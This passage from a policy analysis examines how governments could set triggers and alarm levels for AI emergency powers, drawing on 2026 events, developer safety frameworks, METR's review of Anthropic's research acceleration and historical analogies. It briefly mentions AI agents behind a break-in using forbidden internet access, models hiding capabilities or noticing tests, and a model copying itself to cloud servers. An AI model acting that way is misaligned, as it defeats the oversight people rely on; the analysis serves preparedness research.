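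The EU's listed harms are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues consider the last hard to test under time pressure.

These definitions would be too strict in some cases and too loose in others if used as tests for an emergency. Under SB 53, the theft of a dangerous model's weights is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt, which may be too late for an emergency order to help. Under the EU act, a single death can be a serious incident, which should be reported and investigated but would rarely justify emergency powers.

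Reporting systems also have a different purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how they collect near misses and help organizations learn from them. A low threshold suits that purpose, since an unnecessary report does little harm. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the two state laws are "designed for ongoing oversight, not crisis response."

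An emergency test has to cover three questions that a reporting form can omit: whether the danger is continuing, whether the developer can contain it, and whether the proposed power would help. Gomez and colleagues cite a scale from The Future Society, a policy organization, that similarly separates incidents from emergencies. On that scale, an incident is limited, contained and recoverable, while an emergency moves faster and needs immediate intervention.

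### How each trigger would have worked in 2026

The table applies each trigger to the three events of 2026, using the immediate triggers of Gomez and colleagues as the list of incidents.

| Event | Capability | Incident | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Probably | Yes | No |
| Technology outages, November | No | No | Yes, unless the rule requires proof that AI was the cause |

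A capability trigger for hacking would probably have applied to Mythos as early as April, when Anthropic introduced it. The public release of Fable 5 and Amazon's evidence about its safeguards changed the situation in June, but neither would have counted under a rule based only on capability. None of the incidents on the list had occurred either, because nobody had stolen the weights and Anthropic was able to switch both models off within hours. Under Ortega's broader definition, Amazon's finding would have been an incident if Anthropic had claimed that its safeguards prevented that kind of help.

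The July break-in clearly meets the incident test, because OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that it controlled the agents before it knew they were behind the attack. But nobody in government knew either, so an incident trigger depends on a reporting duty that covers internal testing. A capability trigger would have had a similar problem, since OpenAI was still measuring how well the models could hack.

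The harm trigger would have applied only to the November outages, the one event that officials did not attribute to an AI system's actions. This test is somewhat unfair, because a harm trigger would work best when AI has clearly caused large-scale harm, and none of the three events fit that description. Still, it would have missed both events in which AI systems posed a plausible danger.

### Combined rules

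A better rule for emergency orders would require both a dangerous capability and evidence that the safeguards around it have failed. It would also require that the failure either lets the system act outside its developer's control or gives people help they could not easily get elsewhere. SB 53 makes a similar comparison when it excludes information already publicly available in a substantially similar form.

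The result in June would have depended on whether weaker models could do the same. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about this, but independent testers could have repeated Anthropic's comparison. If the company was right, the rule would not have allowed the order. In July the rule could have applied before the break-in if OpenAI had reported both its models' hacking ability and their forbidden internet access. The rule would not have applied in November.

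The rule needs an exception for stolen or published weights. Anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards in private, so officials may never see evidence of a failure. Theft of a dangerous model should itself count as a failure, as it does in Gomez and colleagues' immediate trigger. Publication should count too, though an order would have to come before the weights went online.

Capability alone could still trigger preparation. China is extending its four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests basing the first two phases on tests for dangerous capabilities and planning safeguards in advance for each level of risk. An American version might require the developer of a model with such capabilities to rehearse a shutdown and keep a contact available at all hours. Congress could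 impose these requirements by ordinary law, which would answer much of Frazier's objection.

For a nationwide declaration, the case for requiring harm is stronger because a declaration makes so many powers available. The rule could require severe harm that is continuing or about to happen, with at least medium confidence that AI is a cause. "About to happen" would have to rest on a specific event, such as a confirmed theft. Otherwise, a general forecast could justify a declaration. If confidence was low, officials would investigate urgently while relying on their existing powers. Under this rule, officials in November would have had to find out why the systems had failed before anyone declared an AI emergency.

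## Judging whether the capability evidence is good enough

If an emergency rule depends on a dangerous capability, someone has to decide whether a particular model has it. Much of the evidence comes from the company that built the model. The leading developers also wrote the most detailed definitions of dangerous capabilities, in their own safety frameworks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developers promise stronger safeguards.

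### How developers define a dangerous capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) includes thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels of concern, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* takes a similar approach, with thresholds called critical capability levels.

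| Area | Threshold | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (Anthropic) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its filters, access controls and protections against theft at least as strong as they are now, and keep testing them |
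| Cyber operations (OpenAI, High) | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically | Add security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| AI research (Anthropic) | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation dramatically speeds up AI progress | Log and analyze all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, take on ambitious security projects and publish risk reports with outside review |

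None of the obligations in the table requires a company to stop training or call in the government. The frameworks are voluntary and govern a company's own safeguards. Anthropic notes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any legal one, and it addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, frameworks like these later served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. An emergency statute could naturally borrow from them too.

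Anthropic's current safety policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. An official who relied on the first list would therefore be using a standard that Anthropic regards as insufficient for the industry. The company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

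The thresholds also aren't tied to specific test results. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one, so it relies on written arguments instead. The wording also changes often. Anthropic's record of revisions lists four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. One revision clarified the threshold for AI research, and another rewrote the one for novel biological weapons. If a statute simply adopted a company's thresholds, the company could change the law by revising them.

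In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, having rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. That uncertainty is a sensible reason to add safeguards, since unnecessary safeguards usually do little harm. It would be far too loose a test for emergency powers, because any model too capable for the existing tests to clear would qualify. OpenAI's framework also gave little guidance on what should happen next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

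### Anthropic's finding of November 10

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, in which the company says it relied on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on results it had already seen. An earlier version of the filing said only that Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently.

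Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as dramatic if the company comes to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the work. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at the doubled rate would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

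That is a much harder test than doubling researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The evaluator METR (2026) calculated that this implied more than double the effective output per researcher, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In a standard economic model where coding and other research work count equally, eight times the code with no change in the rest gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times the output. But progress does not necessarily speed up as much as researchers' output, so anyone certifying an emergency on these grounds would need to know which of the two a company had measured.

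The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card (a document describing a model and its test results) for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

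Expected results are a good reason for a company to strengthen its security, which takes a long time, but a poor basis for an emergency order. In November, Anthropic had not said that any released model had crossed the threshold, so officials would have had nothing specific to restrict. They could reasonably have demanded the evidence behind the forecast.

### What METR found, and what it could not publish

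METR had seen much of that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff examined the company from the inside between August 12 and October 29, and their combined effort equaled that of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

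The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so it is unclear from the published figures whether Anthropic has crossed it. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

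In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR says that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

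An earlier episode suggests that the redactions matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but says they might already have crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the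 line.

Anthropic and its evaluator disagreed mostly about a number close to 2, and agreed that the immediate danger had been low. This is weak support for declaring an emergency but a strong reason to give some public official the unredacted report. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects AI to take over much of AI research soon, wants Congress to subpoena the report.

Anthropic slowed down on its own. In late November, it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

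### Test scores and real-world help

Benchmarks such as those in the Epoch index measure what a model does on well-specified tasks, but the biology threshold concerns whether a person with basic training could make a weapon with the model's help. To measure this, evaluators can have one group of novices carry out a harmless version of the key steps with a model and another group do so without one, then compare their success rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a threat simulation.

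*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of this general kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A model that answers written questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. The beginner may not know what to ask, may not recognize a bad answer, or may lack the manual skills. An official who has seen only a high score on a written biology test could therefore overestimate the model's danger.

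The trial does not prove that the models gave no help, though. If 5% of novices could finish a difficult set of tasks unaided and AI doubled this to 10%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would usually fail to detect the improvement. Officials would care a great deal about that doubling if the weapon could kill thousands. The choice of participants also matters, because help that is of no use to a complete novice might be enough for a trained biologist.

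The bigger uncertainty is about newer models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025. A similar result about software already looks out of date. In early 2025 METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. A year later METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than its earlier estimates suggested, although its new data were very weak evidence of how much. By then some developers were running several AI agents at once, which made their work hard to time. Laboratory trials with people are also slow, so a new generation of models may be out before a trial is finished. The result from Hong and colleagues is good evidence about the models they tested, but an official could not use it to clear a model released in late 2026.

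### Measuring progress by perplexity

Because capability tests are slow and incomplete, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a simpler measure. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare how well their models predict text and use the results in shared safety standards.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Testers can then give it new text and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

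Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached an agreed milestone. Loss appeals to regulators because it still differs between models that get nearly full marks on older benchmarks.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index.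 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan worries that a cap would also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' overall trend, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for them, especially once they had a reason to look for ways around the cap.

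Comparing companies is difficult too, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

Kaplan would rather combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would verify all three. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

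Kaplan's objections rule out using perplexity alone as an emergency test. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power company. But an unusually large fall in loss would be an easily measured early sign that officials should test a new model before its release. A flat loss curve should not reassure them, since o3 improved so much over GPT-4o without such a fall.

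### A checklist for the certifier

The certifier is the person or body whose determination would make an emergency official. Before accepting a claim that a model can or cannot do something, the certifier should be able to answer six questions.

1. Has anyone independent repeated the result? A second team should rerun the important tests from the original data, since a summary can hide a weak method. In May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions. Replication will be harder where the test is secret, as with a classified federal cyber benchmark. Even a repeated positive result can be wrong, and how often depends on how rare real threats are.

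2. Did the testers have the unreleased model? Companies use their strongest models internally first. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one too.

3. Were the safeguards on? Tests without safeguards show what a thief could do with the weights, and tests with them show what a customer could do. The certifier needs both results, clearly labeled. The June dispute over Fable 5 turned partly on this difference.

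4. How hard did the testers try to draw out the ability? Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists two further limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and they might notice more often that they are being tested. Effort matters most when a result is reassuring. A model rarely does well on a hard task by luck, unless it has already seen the answers, but it can easily do badly because nobody asked it properly.

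5. What does the developer gain from the result? A company that wants to release a model gains from a low estimate of danger, and one that wants to impress customers may gain from a high one. Anthropic's November finding appeared in a prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to disclose risks. Outside evaluators have interests as well. METR disclosed that criticizing redactions could cost it future access to companies, and that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

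6. How quickly will the evidence go out of date? Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how scores on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so it can no longer tell the best models apart. A certifier should record the exact model version and the date of each test, and require new tests whenever the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens its safeguards.

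## Setting the alarm level between false alarms and delay

Even good answers to those six questions will give the certifier only a probability that the threat is real. The tests may be wrong about the model, and someone has to decide whether to act before finding out. A false alarm is an emergency declared over a threat that is not real or not serious enough. A miss is a real emergency declared too late or not at all. A rule that makes one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common. An emergency law therefore needs an alarm level, meaning the probability of a real threat above which a given measure is worth taking.

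### The basic rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
- *L* is the loss it would cause if nobody acted.
- *r* is the share of that loss the measure would avert.
- *C* is the cost of the measure, which society pays whether or not the threat is real.

On average the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. This is true when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*), which is the alarm level.

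Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a threat would cause a loss of $1 trillion and a measure would avert half of it. If the measure costs $5 billion, perhaps because it holds back one model for a few weeks, the alarm level is $5 billion divided by $500 billion, or 1%. If it costs $100 billion, perhaps because it shuts down many models for months, the alarm level is 20%. The alarm level for an "AI emergency" therefore varies with the measure being considered.

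The next step is to estimate *p*. Suppose officials receive many alerts about dangerous models, and 1 in 200 concerns a real threat. They have a test that catches 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts, 50 are real, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the other 9,950. Only 45 of the 543 flagged cases are real, so *p* is about 8%, far lower than the test's 90% detection rate might suggest. The $5 billion measure still passes easily because it saves about $41 billion on average, but the $100 billion measure fails.

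Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Chance a flagged threat is real | Alarm level at $5 billion | Alarm level at $100 billion | Measures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% | 20% | Cheap one only |
| 1 in 50 alerts is real | 27% | 1% | 20% | Both |
| 1 in 2,000 alerts is real | 0.9% | 1% | 20% | Neither |
| Test catches 99% of real threats | 9% | 1% | 20% | Cheap one only |
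| Test wrongly flags only 1% | 31% | 1% | 20% | Both |
| Loss is $10 trillion | 8% | 0.1% | 2% | Both |
| Loss is $100 billion | 8% | 10% | Over 100% | Neither |
| Measure averts only 5% of the loss | 8% | 10% | Over 100% | Neither |

Catching more of the real threats reduces misses but barely changes the probability that a flagged threat is real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% nearly quadruples that probability. The last row is about delay. An order to lock down a model may avert half the loss on the day someone tries to steal it and almost none a month later. Officials who wait for better evidence learn more about *p*, but *r* shrinks as they wait.

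When two measures are available, the more expensive one is better only if the extra loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its extra cost. If the $5 billion order averts half the loss and the $100 billion shutdown averts three-quarters, the shutdown costs $95 billion more and saves an extra $250 billion if the threat is real. It is the better choice only if the threat is at least 38% likely.

### Where the rule breaks down

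Too few AI alerts have occurred to estimate the base rate, the share that concern real catastrophic threats. The rate matters because, in the table, both measures are worth taking at 1 in 50 and neither is at 1 in 2,000. Officials can partly avoid this problem by calculating the rate above which each measure is worth taking. With the test in the example, that rate is about 1 in 1,800 for the cheap measure and about 1 in 73 for the expensive one. Experts who can't agree on an exact rate might still agree that it lies between those two figures.

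If *L* includes the end of humanity and someone treats that loss as infinite, the alarm level falls to zero and any evidence, however weak, justifies any measure. The same reasoning can be used against emergency powers, because a president who used them to end free elections would also do damage without an obvious limit. A statute could deal with this by requiring a minimum probability for the most drastic measures, however large the claimed loss. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment has a similar cutoff for the risks it covers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that it leaves out risks assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years, and emerging risks more than two years away. They object that this excludes the new and highly uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. A minimum that applies only to drastic measures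 is easier to defend, because officials could still study less likely risks.

People can also bias the estimates to get the result they want. An official who wants an order can get one by multiplying the estimated loss by ten, and a developer who wants to avoid one can argue for a lower *p*. The rule protects against this only if different people supply the inputs and write down their reasons. Even then, a range that reflects the uncertainty will often be more useful than a single figure.

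### The 1976 swine flu campaign

American health officials faced this kind of choice in February 1976, when tests on Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, found a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. On March 13 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) recommended making enough vaccine for the entire population and offering it to everyone. President Gerald Ford announced the program later that month. Vaccination began on October 1 and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks.

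The pandemic never came. Doctors found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death, among vaccinated people, and officials halted the program on December 16. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports about ten excess cases per million vaccinations, which implies roughly 450 in all.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision to put protecting the public first. David Sencer was the CDC's director at the time and lost his job the following winter. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the program's $137 million budget was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. The decision rule gives this argument some support. If, for illustration, a pandemic would have cost $20 billion and the vaccine would have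 averted half of that, the alarm level based on the budget alone would have been about 1.4%. Most of the experts Sencer consulted thought a pandemic less likely than not, but on these figures even a few percent chance would have been enough to justify the program.

That calculation treats the program as one decision, but officials faced two, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study the next health secretary commissioned, criticize officials for a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided." Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and would soon have slaughtered the roosters they needed, which would have prevented them from restarting production for several months. The decision to make the vaccine was therefore urgent in March, but officials could have waited to decide on the injections,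 which carried the medical risk. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that officials could have prepared the vaccine but held off on mass vaccination until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

Officials had a serious argument against waiting. Krause, who ran the government's infectious disease institute and supported the program, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that they expected any epidemic in September or October and wanted people vaccinated before then. Leading skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared, but a fast-moving virus might not have allowed two months. Krause cites a much later estimate, unavailable in 1976, that each infected person would have passed this virus to only 1.1 or 1.2 others, too few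 for a major epidemic.

Officials also made the plan hard to revise. Sencer and the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, and Cooper kept telling Ford that a pandemic was possible with probability "unknown." As the summer passed without further outbreaks, Ford therefore had no earlier estimate to compare with the news. One scientist told Neustadt and Fineberg that the advisory committee in effect counted only a pandemic without a vaccination program as a failure. On that view a false alarm carries no penalty, so *C* is zero and the alarm level is zero too.

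When experts will not give probabilities, *Reflections* recommends asking them a question that one of the CDC's advisers asked at the time: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and what would we do instead? A certifier could require a written answer before signing any AI order. Sencer and Millar conclude that turning a program into a presidential initiative makes it harder to change or stop. An agency order may therefore be easier to withdraw than a White House declaration.

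### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

The campaign may have damaged public trust. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of confidence in officials. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small, but admitted that nobody had good information. Tornado warnings provide better data because there are many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

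In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms mattered about as much as the length of advance warning. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

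In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked households about their behavior within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, even though they did not perceive false alarms as more common. But much of the earlier research reviewed in the paper, on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, found no such effect.

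*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also found no cry-wolf effect. In surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Respondents estimated the rate at about 39% on average, but the actual rate for their counties was about 87%. The lack of an effect may be partly because the counties' rates differed so little, since about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Together, the studies support a modest cry-wolf effect that varies by place and hazard.

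Misses can damage trust too. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a 2023 experiment in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, because they stopped believing forecasts of safe seasons. If a government missed an AI emergency, people might likewise doubt its later reassurances.

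An AI order compels companies, so unlike a siren it doesn't depend on millions of people choosing to take shelter. If false alarms damaged officials' credibility, judges would probably defer less or developers would volunteer less evidence. Officials can add this loss to the rule as a cost *F* that arises only when the alarm is false. The alarm level then becomes (*C* + *F*) / (*r* × *L* + *F*). In the illustrative example, an *F* of $20 billion raises the cheap measure's alarm level from 1% to about 5% and the expensive one's from 20% to 23%. The cheap measure is still justified at a probability of 8%, unless the credibility lost to a false alarm costs more than about $40 billion. The risk of losing credibility is a good reason to avoid weak orders, but it does not justify waiting for near-certainty.

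### How officials come to miss a real threat

Officials who fear a false alarm can put off deciding while they argue over a fixed threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as research on climate negotiations has found. The dispute between Anthropic and METR over whether research had sped up by slightly more or slightly less than a factor of two could easily have this effect. The decision rule makes that dispute less important, because if a measure is worth taking at both a 1.8-fold and a 2.1-fold speedup, officials can take it without settling which figure is right.

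Waiting for certainty can also cause officials to miss an emergency. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) caution in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that scientists may not fully agree about the most serious AI risks until an emergency is dangerously close. With an alarm level of 1% or even 20%, officials should normally act while most experts still think the threat is probably not real. Most of their alarms will therefore be false, and they will need to say so in advance.

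Officials are blamed both for overreacting and for acting too late, so blame does not consistently push them in either direction. Krause was criticized for moving too fast on swine flu and then too slowly on AIDS. Critics likewise faulted the World Health Organization for overreacting to influenza in 2009 and reacting late to Ebola in 2014. But when officials miss an emergency, there is often no decision to criticize. The National Emergencies Act never requires a president to consider declaring an emergency, so during the Hugging Face incident the White House could monitor events without ever recording a decision not to declare one.

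### Remedies for delay

A graded scale would let officials respond to moderate evidence without declaring a full emergency. The United States tried this for terrorism after the September 11 attacks, with five colors from green to red. The level stayed at yellow or above, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*, and some critics thought the Bush administration used it for political purposes. *The Current Threat Level* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2010) cites an estimate that an orange alert cost the federal government $1 billion a week, while states received few specifics about the threat.

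In 2009 a government task force found indifference to the color-coded threat alert system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Its members split evenly over whether to keep the colors, but all wanted reform. In their report, which Security Debrief reproduced, they judged that the scale had served institutions fairly well but the public poorly. Schneier's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* best explains the failure. The military's DEFCON scale also has five levels, but units have specific procedures to carry out whenever the level changes. The color scale required no particular action from anyone, so ordinary people could only worry.

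The Department of Homeland Security dropped its color-coded threat levels in 2011. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* describes the replacement, which has two kinds of alert, one for a credible threat and one for a credible threat that is also specific and impending. Each alert has an end date. An AI scale should also attach a list of measures to each level, with the least expensive ones at the lowest level, so that officials don't spend their time debating the label.

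Short provisional measures work well here because they keep *C* low while testers find out more. In the example, a first positive test raises the probability to 8%, enough to justify a $5 billion order. Suppose a second team then runs an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first. A second positive result raises the probability to about 62%, enough to justify the $100 billion measure. A negative result lowers it to about 0.9%, just below the alarm level for the $5 billion order, so officials should lift the order. About seven in eight provisional orders would end this way. That is a high rate of false alarms, but each would be brief, and officials could announce the expected rate beforehand. One bill before Congress would allow a provisional order of 45 days. However, officials might renew such orders out of habit, or the second team might share the first team's blind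 spots, so that its result adds little.

A deadline for a yes-or-no decision would require someone to decide. Within, say, 72 hours of a defined kind of alert, a named official would have to approve or refuse a measure and give written reasons. The deadline should apply only to the step that cannot wait. In the swine flu campaign, Sencer's two-week limit for ordering eggs also rushed the decision to vaccinate the whole country. The law would also need a default in case the official misses the deadline. The default should be to act if the measure imposes a light burden and has a low alarm level, and to do nothing until someone signs if it imposes a heavy burden.

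Automatic triggers reduce delay the most, because no one has to make a decision during the crisis. They are most useful when a response loses its value within hours and everyone can recognize the triggering event, such as a confirmed theft of model weights. They work badly with noisy measurements. If the trigger had been a doubling of AI progress, whether Anthropic set it off would have depended on METR's choice of method. Developers could also aim to stay just below the threshold. Automatic triggers are therefore better for starting a short hold, an order to preserve records or the 72-hour clock than for starting a national emergency.

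These remedies would work best together. A recognizable event would start a short hold automatically, an official would have to confirm or end it by a deadline, and a second test would inform any decision to take stronger measures.

### Preparing responses before anyone agrees on a threshold

Mengesha and colleagues think governments put too much effort into predicting which AI threat will arrive. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. They propose imagining a wide range of crises and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers today, who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown? Officials can answer those questions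 without agreeing on how likely the event is.

In this method, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as containing a model's deployment, not something a model can do. The team collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each capability and scenario pair, raters judge whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects.

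In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities. All but one generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government missing any of those 12 might fail. Existing institutions coped better with the biological and cyber scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team tried. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The ranking changed when the team counted only measures that would decisively stop a crisis. Mobilizing institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a model's deployment in 32%.

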